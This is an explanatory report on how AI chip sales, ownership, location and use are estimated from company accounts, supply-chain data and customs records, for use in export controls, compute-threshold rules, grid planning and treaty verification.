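# Why information about AI chip sales, computing clusters and large training runs is scarce, and how governments can collect it

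## What governments need to know about AI computing power, and who already knows it

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Google designs. Governments now make policy about the computing power these chips provide, usually shortened to compute. They restrict which countries may buy the chips, set safety requirements for models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and have to find electricity for the buildings that house the hardware. Private companies hold most of the information governments need for these decisions, and they publish little of it.

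Compute can mean a rate or a total. Both are based on the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A training run produces or substantially improves a model by running a training program on many chips, and its size is the total number of FLOP it uses. After training, the developer runs the model to answer users' requests, which is called inference. Most AI compute already went to inference in early 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), so a count of chips doesn't show how much compute is available for training.

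A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so operators use fast networks to link thousands of chips into a cluster that can work on one task. A data center is the building that houses a cluster. It may hold several clusters, along with servers that aren't used for AI.

Chips also differ a good deal in speed, so simply counting them is misleading. The research group Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform per second by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two thirds of an H100. The conversion doesn't account for memory or networking, so two fleets with the same total can be good at different tasks.

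A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold for safety rules, would take 58 days on 10,000 H100s running at their rated speed. Real clusters run well below that speed. At 40 percent of it, a figure assumed here for illustration, the run would take nearly five months, or about two weeks on 100,000 chips.

### Four questions about the same chips

Governments need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are, who owns them, who uses them, and for what. The owner is not always the user. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon had installed about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at a site in Indiana, equivalent to some 470,000 H100s. Amazon owns the hardware, but the AI developer Anthropic is probably its only or main user. An inventory of Anthropic's own chips would therefore miss the whole site, while an inventory of Amazon's would make Amazon look better equipped to train its own models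 than it was. Neither inventory would show whether the chips were used in a given week for training or for answering customers.

In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total computing power of AI chips from five vendors (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes a separate dataset on who owns the chips. Five hyperscalers, the very large companies that own data centers and mostly also rent out computing power, held 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, though a significant minority of chips belongs to "Other" owners whom Epoch AI cannot fully break down.

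It is even harder to know how much computing power each AI company uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But Epoch AI puts 90 percent probability on a range of 1.0 to 2.5 million for DeepMind. The range is this wide mainly because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other businesses. The estimates also depend on definitions, such as whose computing power to count when Microsoft runs an OpenAI model on its own chips for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that the way such cases are counted can change its figures for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent.

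Company accounts mislead most easily about where chips end up. Nvidia sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, it reported $12.0 billion of revenue from Taiwan, about 15 percent of its $81.6 billion total, but that share does not show how many of the chips went to Taiwanese data centers. Several of the firms that build servers around Nvidia's chips have their headquarters in Taiwan, so much of that hardware probably left the island again.

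### From designer to renter

An Nvidia chip passes through many companies before anyone trains a model on it. Nvidia designs the chip, and other companies manufacture it. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names the main suppliers: TSMC and Samsung make the silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the products. Nvidia then sells to what it calls direct customers, including server makers, distributors and some cloud companies, and indirect customers buy from them. Finally, a cloud company installs the servers and rents them to a developer, who may never visit the data center.

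TSMC, the foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs), knows how many wafers it made and for whom, but TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* acknowledges that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the finished products. In October 2024, for example, the company notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that a chip it had already made for one customer might have reached a restricted entity. That entity was Huawei, the Chinese technology company under US sanctions, and the chips had travelled through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025).

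Nvidia can trace its chips further down the supply chain, but not all the way to the final user. It knows its direct customers, three of which accounted for 54 percent of its revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Beyond them, it depends on what resellers tell it, and it acknowledges that its products are also sold on an unauthorized "gray market". Server makers publish little about what they know, but they must at least know how many racks of servers they built and the addresses they shipped them to.

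Apart from the users themselves, cloud companies know the most about how AI chips are used. They collect data for billing and maintenance that would be useful to regulators. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the type of chip, the chip-hours consumed, the layout of the network, and power draw. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can probably use such records to tell a large training run from inference and estimate its FLOP. But a provider cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. A provider's records are also incomplete if the customer uses other providers. OpenAI, for example, rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and each sees only the computing power it supplies.

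| Party | What it knows | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Chips sold, by model; direct customers | Final location after resale; what users run |
| Foundry | Wafers made, and for which designer | Who ends up with the finished product |
| Server maker | Servers built, their configuration, delivery address | What happens after delivery; who rents the servers |
| Cloud company | Its own chips and sites; customers' accounts, chip-hours and power draw | Customers' data and code; their use of other clouds; the real owner behind an account, unless it checks |
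| Renting developer | Purpose and size of each run; its total use across all clouds | The provider's full stock of chips; rivals' capacity |

Companies at the top of this chain know most about how many chips there are, and those at the bottom know most about what the chips are used for. Google is an exception. It designs TPUs, runs data centers and trains models, so it could in principle answer all four questions about the TPUs it keeps. But outsiders find these chips harder to count, because chips that a company makes for its own use generate no sales revenue from which to estimate their number.

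### Why so little becomes public

Competition is the obvious reason developers keep their computing capacity private. The size of a developer's fleet gives rivals a hint of how large its next model could be and how many customers it can serve. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time, as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI gives a 10 percent chance that these figures cover whole facilities, including cooling, and not just the computers. In that case, the estimate of OpenAI's capacity would fall from 1.74 million H100-equivalents to little more than 1 million. The best available power figure for Anthropic comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor with something to gain, wrote for its own investors.

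Suppliers keep their customers' information confidential as well as their own. A cloud company that published a customer's chip-hours would soon lose customers. Nvidia gives the revenue shares of its three largest direct customers but doesn't name them. In its annual accounts, it reports that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue through cloud purchases. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Several companies know the customer's identity for certain, but readers of the accounts have to guess. Nvidia also relies on trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements to protect its technology.

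Security is another reason for secrecy. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute information in a regulator's files could become a prime target for spies. A list of the largest clusters, with their addresses and safeguards, would help a thief or a saboteur. It is hard to judge how much of the current secrecy is due to security concerns, because companies also have commercial reasons for it. Very large data centers are difficult to hide from satellites, so secrecy protects their contents better than their locations.

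Companies have no general duty to disclose this information. Nvidia publishes its revenue because it has duties to investors, but a privately held AI developer has no comparable duty to the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how regulators can get stuck when a company uses a model only in-house. The regulator needs facts such as training compute to establish that the company falls under its rules, but it has no power to demand those facts until it has established that. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

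Ownership has also changed. Governments bought and ran many of the leading supercomputers of earlier decades, so they didn't have to ask anyone else for information about them. Private companies now own most of the largest AI systems.

Existing records serve other purposes. Nvidia's "Compute & Networking" segment combines data-center hardware with products for cars. In early 2026 the company changed the categories in which it reports revenue by market, which helps investors follow its new lines of business but makes it harder to keep a consistent series. As Heim and colleagues note, the European Union already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity to report energy use, data traffic and waste heat. The purpose is environmental, and their list of what operators report does not include the number of AI chips. Customs codes exist to set duties,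 and building permits exist to control land use. Researchers can learn something from all of these records, but only by making assumptions about price, chip type or power per chip.

### Which facts would change a decision

Missing information is a problem for a government only if having it could change what the government does. A fact is "decision-relevant" here if at least one plausible value of it would lead to a different choice. This test excludes even some interesting facts. For example, knowing whether the world holds 15 or 18 million H100-equivalents would, on its own, change almost nothing a government does.

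Export licensing requires precise information about individual buyers. Under the US rules of October 2023, exports above certain performance thresholds need a license if they go to China or a number of other countries, or if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of a narrower group that includes China. Before a shipment leaves, the official reviewing the application must know exactly who the buyer is, who owns it and where the chips will run. The licenses that the US government granted in February 2026 for small amounts of Nvidia's H200 chip, for example, name specific customers in China and require an inspection in the United States first.

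To judge whether the controls are working at all, a government needs a rough estimate of the restricted country's total chip stock. An estimate that is right to within a factor of two, updated a few times a year, may well be enough to decide whether to tighten the controls, relax them or spend more on enforcement. The government also needs to know about chip use, because a company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them abroad.

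For safety rules with compute thresholds, estimates need to be precise enough to show whether a training run is above or below the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold and predicted that only a few companies would reach it, once or twice a year each, though that prediction is probably out of date. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, a run estimated at 10^27 FLOP is safely over the threshold, but one estimated at 8 × 10^25 could be on either side. How soon the government needs the information depends on the rule. If developers must notify it before training starts, it needs the information weeks ahead, but if they must publish test results, the information can wait until the model is finished.

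Regulators can infer less than they used to from a developer's hardware about whether it has crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A million H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their rated speed could perform that many operations in about a day and a half, if they could all work on one task. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had more than a million at the end of 2025. A regulator can still rule out a developer with a small fleet, but a large fleet shows only that the developer could have crossed the threshold. To learn whether it did, the regulator needs records from the developer or its cloud providers.

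Power planners need to know how many megawatts a site will draw, where it will be and when it will need the power. They don't need the names of the models, and a national total is of little help in sizing a substation. They can probably tolerate a 20 percent error in one site's load, but they need to know the right county. The load should cover the whole facility, which draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside. Monthly updates would add little, but planners need the information years in advance, since Nvidia describes expanding energy capacity as a complex, multi-year process. This makes them unusually dependent on announcements. Nvidia cautions in its annual report that public statements of intent to buy its products are often non-binding, and a utility that builds for every announced project will overbuild.

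International agreements set the hardest standard because undeclared chips matter most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) states that governments can be confident no covert development is under way if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and verifiably doing something else. Suppose an inventory captures 99 percent of 15 million H100-equivalents, which would be excellent coverage for economic statistics. The missing 150,000, gathered in one cluster and running at 40 percent of their theoretical peak speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about ten days. Inspectors would therefore need near-complete coverage and a way to detect any gap before someone could exploit it.

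The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would combine mandatory declarations with supply-chain records and physical inspections. According to the draft, there is some hope of detecting even a classified government program, because it has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That argument is stronger for chips from TSMC's customers than for chips a country makes itself.

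### Public knowledge and government knowledge

Little of this information is public, but governments have some of it. Export licensing offices see applications that the public does not. TSMC has given the US and Taiwanese authorities unpublished documents about the diverted chip. While Executive Order 14110 was in force, the US government was entitled to reports on clusters and training runs that companies did not have to share with anyone else.

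Intelligence agencies may know far more, and Sastry and colleagues mention classified methods as a supplement to public satellite imagery. Outsiders cannot infer what the agencies know from their silence, because an agency with excellent sources would be as quiet as one with none. The clearest public statement is narrower. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of new advanced models only after their public announcement. Several of them worked at OpenAI, so their remark is some evidence of what companies told officials, but not of what officials learned by other means.

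Confidential knowledge is also useful to few people beyond the agency that holds it and perhaps a minister. A legislature cannot debate figures it has not seen, and a treaty partner has little reason to accept an accusation based on secret evidence. Even within one government, an intelligence estimate of foreign clusters may never reach the officials who plan the power grid.

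## Estimating chip sales from company accounts

Nvidia does not publish how many AI chips it sells, but it has to report its revenue to investors every quarter. Dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough count. Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales dataset, the source of the global total in the previous section, applies this idea to Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, and uses other evidence for companies that publish less.

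### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the dataset first isolates Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware. Nvidia splits its data-center revenue into "Compute" and "Networking", which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. In the year to January 2025, Compute brought in $102.3 billion of the $115.3 billion total. Epoch AI subtracts the few percent of Compute revenue that came from software and cloud services.

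The next step is to divide the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal about it when they present quarterly results. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200), brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70 percent of data-center compute revenue in the next quarter. Epoch AI estimates the split when the executives don't disclose it.

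Price is the least certain input because contracts are confidential. Press and analyst estimates for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so Epoch AI starts with the reported price of a rack, allows for its networking equipment, and estimates $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the first version. At those prices, the $11 billion of January 2025 corresponds to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips. To combine the uncertainties, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times with prices and shares drawn at random from their ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) and reports the median and a 90 percent interval.

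Nvidia sells some of its chips already built into servers, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip gives too high a count, because the revenue also covers other components. In one cost breakdown, the price of an eight-chip H100 server, including networking, is 38 percent higher than the price of its chips. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this.

### How well the estimate fits Nvidia's own totals

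In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, excluding China. That is an average of $25,000 per chip, but both numbers look rounded. If the true count was between 3.5 and 4.5 million and the revenue between $95 and $105 billion, the average price could have been from $21,000 to $30,000.

Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper chips. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000, it would be 4.2 million. Some of that revenue may instead have come from server parts, software, or a lesser chip called the L40, which Epoch AI does not count separately. Epoch AI chose prices somewhat above most of those reported in 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's figure.

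Huang also gave a total for Blackwell. Both totals run through October 2025 and exclude China. The table compares them with the model. The last row assumes that a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s, the ratio in Epoch AI's figures for a large site in Texas.

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
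| Both together | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100-equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

The model fits Nvidia's Hopper total partly because Epoch AI adjusted it to fit, so the Hopper row is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the team raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had been.

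Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 15 percent too low. Rounding can't explain the gap, because Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell dies (pieces of silicon), two to a chip, and the model's 2.54 million chips would contain only about 5.1 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have attributed some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain why one count is high and the other low. But the 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent only around $8 billion, which would buy about 200,000 Blackwells at $40,000 each. That is less than half of the shortfall, so the model's Blackwell prices are probably too high as well. Epoch AI prices every Blackwell as one of the two most common versions, although Nvidia also sells cheaper ones.

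An error of 7 percent in total computing power is small for most purposes. However, the comparison covers only cumulative sales, not single quarters, and it ends before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the Rubin platform earned nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, its first in production. If all of that revenue came from chips priced at $50,000 each, Nvidia shipped about 400,000 of them. At $80,000 each, it shipped about 250,000. Both prices are illustrative assumptions, and any count of Rubin chips will be about this uncertain until better price reports appear.

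### Google, Amazon and the Chinese designers

Google reports no sales of the TPUs it keeps, but it buys them from Broadcom, a listed chip company that completes the design and orders production from TSMC. In its 2024 fiscal year, Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI chips and networking. Its executives said that custom processors made up 65 to 70 percent of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion. The other large customer for these processors was Meta, which reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta disclosed the sum only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting Meta's spending leaves $7 to $7.5 billion in sales to Google.

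A chip with one buyer has no market price, so Epoch AI estimates one by adding Broadcom's profit to the likely costs of silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. If a chip costs *c* to make and the gross margin is *m*, the price is *c* / (1 − *m*). A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a margin of 60 percent. Epoch AI considers margins from 50 to 65 percent plausible, which gives prices from $10,000 to about $14,300. For the same revenue, the lowest price implies about 40 percent more chips than the highest.

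Epoch AI also has to guess which TPU versions Google bought in each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026 it revised its assumptions about this mix and the margins. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their estimated computing power by 36 percent, because more of them were now assumed to be recent versions. In April, Epoch AI put Google's TPU stock at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Both ends of that interval are within 25 percent of the estimate, a smaller difference than the 36 percent revision in January, so the true uncertainty may well be wider.

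Epoch AI had no usable revenue figure for Amazon's Trainium2, so it estimated how many of the chips two large data centers held and what share of all Trainium2 chips that was. In early January 2026 it published a total of 2.5 million. On February 5 Amazon announced that 1.4 million chips had "landed", which meant the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's number, though "landed" could mean either delivered or running. It leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

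Estimates of Huawei's chip numbers come from outside the company, and they disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, while the US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly counting only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI assumes about 800,000 and converts them into 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all of Huawei's production, the total would be below 160,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's interval almost excludes that possibility, which reflects a judgment about which source to believe. US officials who rely on their own department's figure would reach a very different view of China's chip industry.

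Unlike Nvidia, Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese chip designer, publishes the number of units it sells, and it reported 117,436 for 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 low-cost chips for small devices, a number it infers from that product line's revenue, which leaves about 110,000 data-center chips. This count is fairly reliable, but converting it to H100-equivalents adds uncertainty because published speeds for the chip vary. Epoch AI assumes each chip is equivalent to 0.26 H100s, which gives a total of about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

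AMD's disclosures fall in between. It reports AI chips and ordinary server processors in one revenue line, and its most useful disclosure is that AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only narrow AMD's AI chip revenue to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion.

### A cross-check from memory and packaging

Every leading AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and nearly all need a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS to join the two. Both the memory and the packaging were scarce in 2024 and 2025, so their supply is a useful check on the sales estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Components dataset multiplies the estimated number of each chip by the memory and packaging it requires, adds an allowance for unsold stock and failed units, and compares the result with what suppliers produced.

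By this calculation, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the $35 billion of high-bandwidth memory sold in 2025, and about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. The real number of chips therefore cannot be much higher than estimated. If the four companies had made 20 percent more of every chip, they would have needed more memory and packaging than existed. The check is worse at detecting an overcount, since leftover memory could have gone to other buyers or into storage.

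It is also not fully independent of the sales estimates. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the dataset notes that errors in those estimates carry over, because it uses the same chip counts. Analysts' separate estimates are more convincing. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with 187,000 in Epoch AI's model. It estimated 70,000 for Broadcom, compared with 51,000 for Google's TPUs in the model, although Broadcom also packages chips for other customers. The outside evidence therefore also supports the Nvidia numbers better than the Google numbers.

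Supply figures can also reveal buyers who publish nothing. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's high-bandwidth memory went to buyers other than the four companies. That fits reports that Chinese firms were stockpiling it before US export controls took effect in December.

### Assigning the chips to owners

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset divides the sales totals among buyers. For Nvidia, it starts from the company's repeated statements that large cloud companies, or hyperscalers, account for about half of its data-center revenue. The dataset's *Methodology* combines that figure with analysts' estimates for each buyer and the buyers' capital spending. For 2025 it assigns 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle.

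Large buyers get discounts, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the chipmaker's revenue. If they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as they would at the average price. With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10 percent, this adds 3 to 6 percent to their chip count.

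Analysts need to check press reports of single deals against company accounts. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for one site in Texas. That would be $100,000 per chip, about twice the usual price even with networking included. The total would also exceed Oracle's entire capital spending in the year to November 2025, which was about $35 billion. Epoch AI suspects that the sum covers a later expansion or other equipment.

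The best-documented owner is CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. When it listed its shares in 2025, it disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, or 1,440 watts per chip including the surrounding equipment. Since then it has published only its capacity in megawatts, which Epoch AI converts into chips using assumptions about which chip models it bought. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. As a check on this estimate, renting out the installed chips at typical prices would have earned CoreWeave $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion it reported.

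Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They owned only about 60 percent of the computing power from Nvidia chips, but their overall share is higher because Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's newsletter cited the same dataset but described the five companies' share as "about two-thirds", so the estimate supports nothing more precise than "roughly 70 percent".

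About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners, mostly smaller cloud companies, for whom there is no comprehensive breakdown. The assumption that Broadcom's TPU revenue shows what Google owns is also out of date from 2026 on. Broadcom's chief executive said in September 2026 that the company was shipping TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

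### What Nvidia's filings leave out

Nvidia now divides its data-center revenue into "Hyperscale" and everything else, but does not list the companies in either group. In a table from May 2026, Nvidia gave hyperscale revenue of $33.8 billion for the quarter to January 2026, but three months later it gave $42.2 billion for the same quarter. It had moved one company into the group because of "a change in their business model" and recalculated past figures. This reclassification alone raised the hyperscale share of that quarter's data-center revenue from 54 to 68 percent.

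Nvidia does not name the company, but subtracting the May table from the August table shows that it spent $4.7 billion in the quarter to April 2025 and $0.3 billion, $4.8 billion and $8.4 billion in the next three quarters. The total of $18 billion is 9 percent of data-center revenue for the year, about as much as Epoch AI attributes to Amazon or to Google. Any government that wants to know who could train the largest models needs to know about a buyer of that size, but these purchases became visible only because Nvidia changed a label. Nvidia's "Hyperscale" group also probably no longer matches Epoch AI's five companies, which makes the "about half" remark harder to use.

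Company accounts are even less helpful for working out where chips are. Nvidia used to sort its revenue by billing address. On that basis, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of revenue in the quarter to July 2025, as Wccftech reported from the company's filing. Total revenue was $46.7 billion, so Singapore's share was more than $10 billion. According to the filing, customers use Singapore for "centralized invoicing", and *NVIDIA Q2 2026*, a summary of the earnings call, adds that the invoices were mainly for US customers. Some of the money also came from makers of gaming cards. The 22 percent figure, though accurate about billing, is therefore almost useless for estimating how many AI chips were in Singapore. Nvidia has since switched to sorting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. This removes the distortion caused by invoicing through Singapore, but sales of chips for a data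 center that a US company builds in Malaysia now count as US revenue.

None of this breaks any rule. Investors want to know whether Nvidia depends too heavily on a few customers and whether its sales will keep growing, and they can judge both reasonably well from the filings.

### The latest totals and how far to trust them

Epoch AI estimates that the companies it covers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them that year. It also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales in 2026 grew at that rate, they would total roughly 25 million H100-equivalents and bring the cumulative total to about 45 million. That rate is plausible for Nvidia, which reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Shipments of Google's chips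 are growing faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power shipped the quarter before.

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page, the top of most intervals in the dataset is about twice the bottom, and Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures. Since Nvidia made most of the chips, the world total is probably more reliable than the figures for most other designers. Growth rates should be even more reliable, because an error that is the same every year cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. For example, if Epoch AI's prices are 10 percent too high every year, its chip counts are too low by the same proportion every year, and the growth rate is unaffected.

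Epoch AI's total leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel and various start-ups, which Epoch AI believes make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It also excludes unsold stock, which can be large, and Reuters reported that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. Sold chips may also not be in use yet, because Nvidia books the revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and weeks or months can pass before the chip runs in a data center.

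Governments can therefore use company accounts to work out roughly how much AI computing power the world has bought and how fast the total is growing. The accounts contain little information about where the chips are and almost none about what they are used for. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners puts location outside the scope of the dataset, and the ownership figures do not show who rents the chips. Tesla is an exception on use. It told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, but did not explain how it made the conversion.

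A global sales total is still useful to a government that counts chips by other means, because it shows how many chips were missed. If registers and inspections around the world had found 30 million H100-equivalents, and vendors had sold 45 million, about a third would be unaccounted for. Company accounts could not show which countries the missing chips were in.

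## Tracing chips across borders from customs records and smuggling cases

Customs offices record where a shipment came from and which country it entered, details that company accounts leave out. Most governments publish monthly totals by type of product, and AI hardware is now expensive enough to stand out in them. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia grew from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported from Taiwanese trade figures. It is harder to establish why they grew. Companies were building data centers in Malaysia, and some buyers were trying to get ahead of a planned US export rule. Some of the servers may also have gone on to China in breach of US export controls.

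### What a customs code covers

Almost every country sorts goods by the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a product code mean the same thing everywhere. No six-digit code is specific to AI, so *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026) adds up three codes as a substitute. Code 8471.50 covers processing units, including complete Nvidia servers but also those that run a company's email. Code 8471.80 covers other computer units, such as the boards that hold the chips inside an AI server. Code 8473.30 covers parts and accessories, including graphics cards for gamers.

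Trade under the three codes came to $272 billion in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier. AI probably explains most of the growth but much less of the total. Data that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with the study show that world imports under these codes were already about $24 billion in January 2022, before the boom. The average in early 2025 was around $45 billion a month. If trade in ordinary equipment had held steady, it would have made up about half of that monthly average.

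Searching for the chips themselves works even less well. The United States has a ten-digit code for GPUs, but de Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would suggest, probably because most GPUs arrive inside servers or on cards. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the same problem for chips of every kind. It estimates that the United States must import around 15 percent of the world's chips, but official US chip imports are $40 billion, or 3 percent of world imports.

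Two customs offices can also record the same goods under different codes. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each recorded roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under the three codes combined. The US recorded most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded more under each of the other two codes than under 8471.50. Comparing 8471.50 alone would have shown a large discrepancy, even though the combined totals roughly matched.

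### From trade figures to national shares

In October 2026 Epoch AI released its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records with data on domestic production. The main result, reported in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

To make this kind of estimate, an analyst first has to separate AI hardware from everything else under the same customs codes, then subtract what each country exports again. Mexico, for example, imports a great deal of AI hardware from Taiwan, but mostly assembles it for the US market. The analyst then adds domestic production, because a Huawei chip that stays in China doesn't appear in customs records. Finally, the analyst converts dollars into computing power, using the same uncertain chip prices as the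 sales estimates.

An error in the estimate for China would change China's share much more than the US share. If China had twice as much computing power as estimated, and other countries' amounts stayed the same, its share would rise from 10 to 18 percent, while the US share would fall only from 72 to 65 percent. So the explorer is good evidence that the United States has several times as much computing power as China, but much weaker evidence of how much China has. Smuggling makes China's amount harder to estimate, since a server that crosses a border under a false description may count toward the wrong country or be missing from the data.

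### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear in both countries' customs records, as an export in one and an import in the other. Statisticians call these paired records mirror statistics and compare them to find errors and fraud. In September 2026 Epoch AI applied the method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

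Smuggling would produce this pattern if the shipper lied in Malaysia and the buyer told the truth in China. The shipper has a reason to lie because Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for exporting or transshipping advanced US chips. The buyer has less reason to, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. Malaysian customs has caught shippers doing roughly this. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 72 servers with advanced AI chips that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In October they seized another 30, declared as electric components. Officials suspected one syndicate of five such attempts, including the one in June, according to AP's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*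 (2026). The two seizures were worth around $25 million together, less than 1 percent of the gap, and both happened after the period the gap covers.

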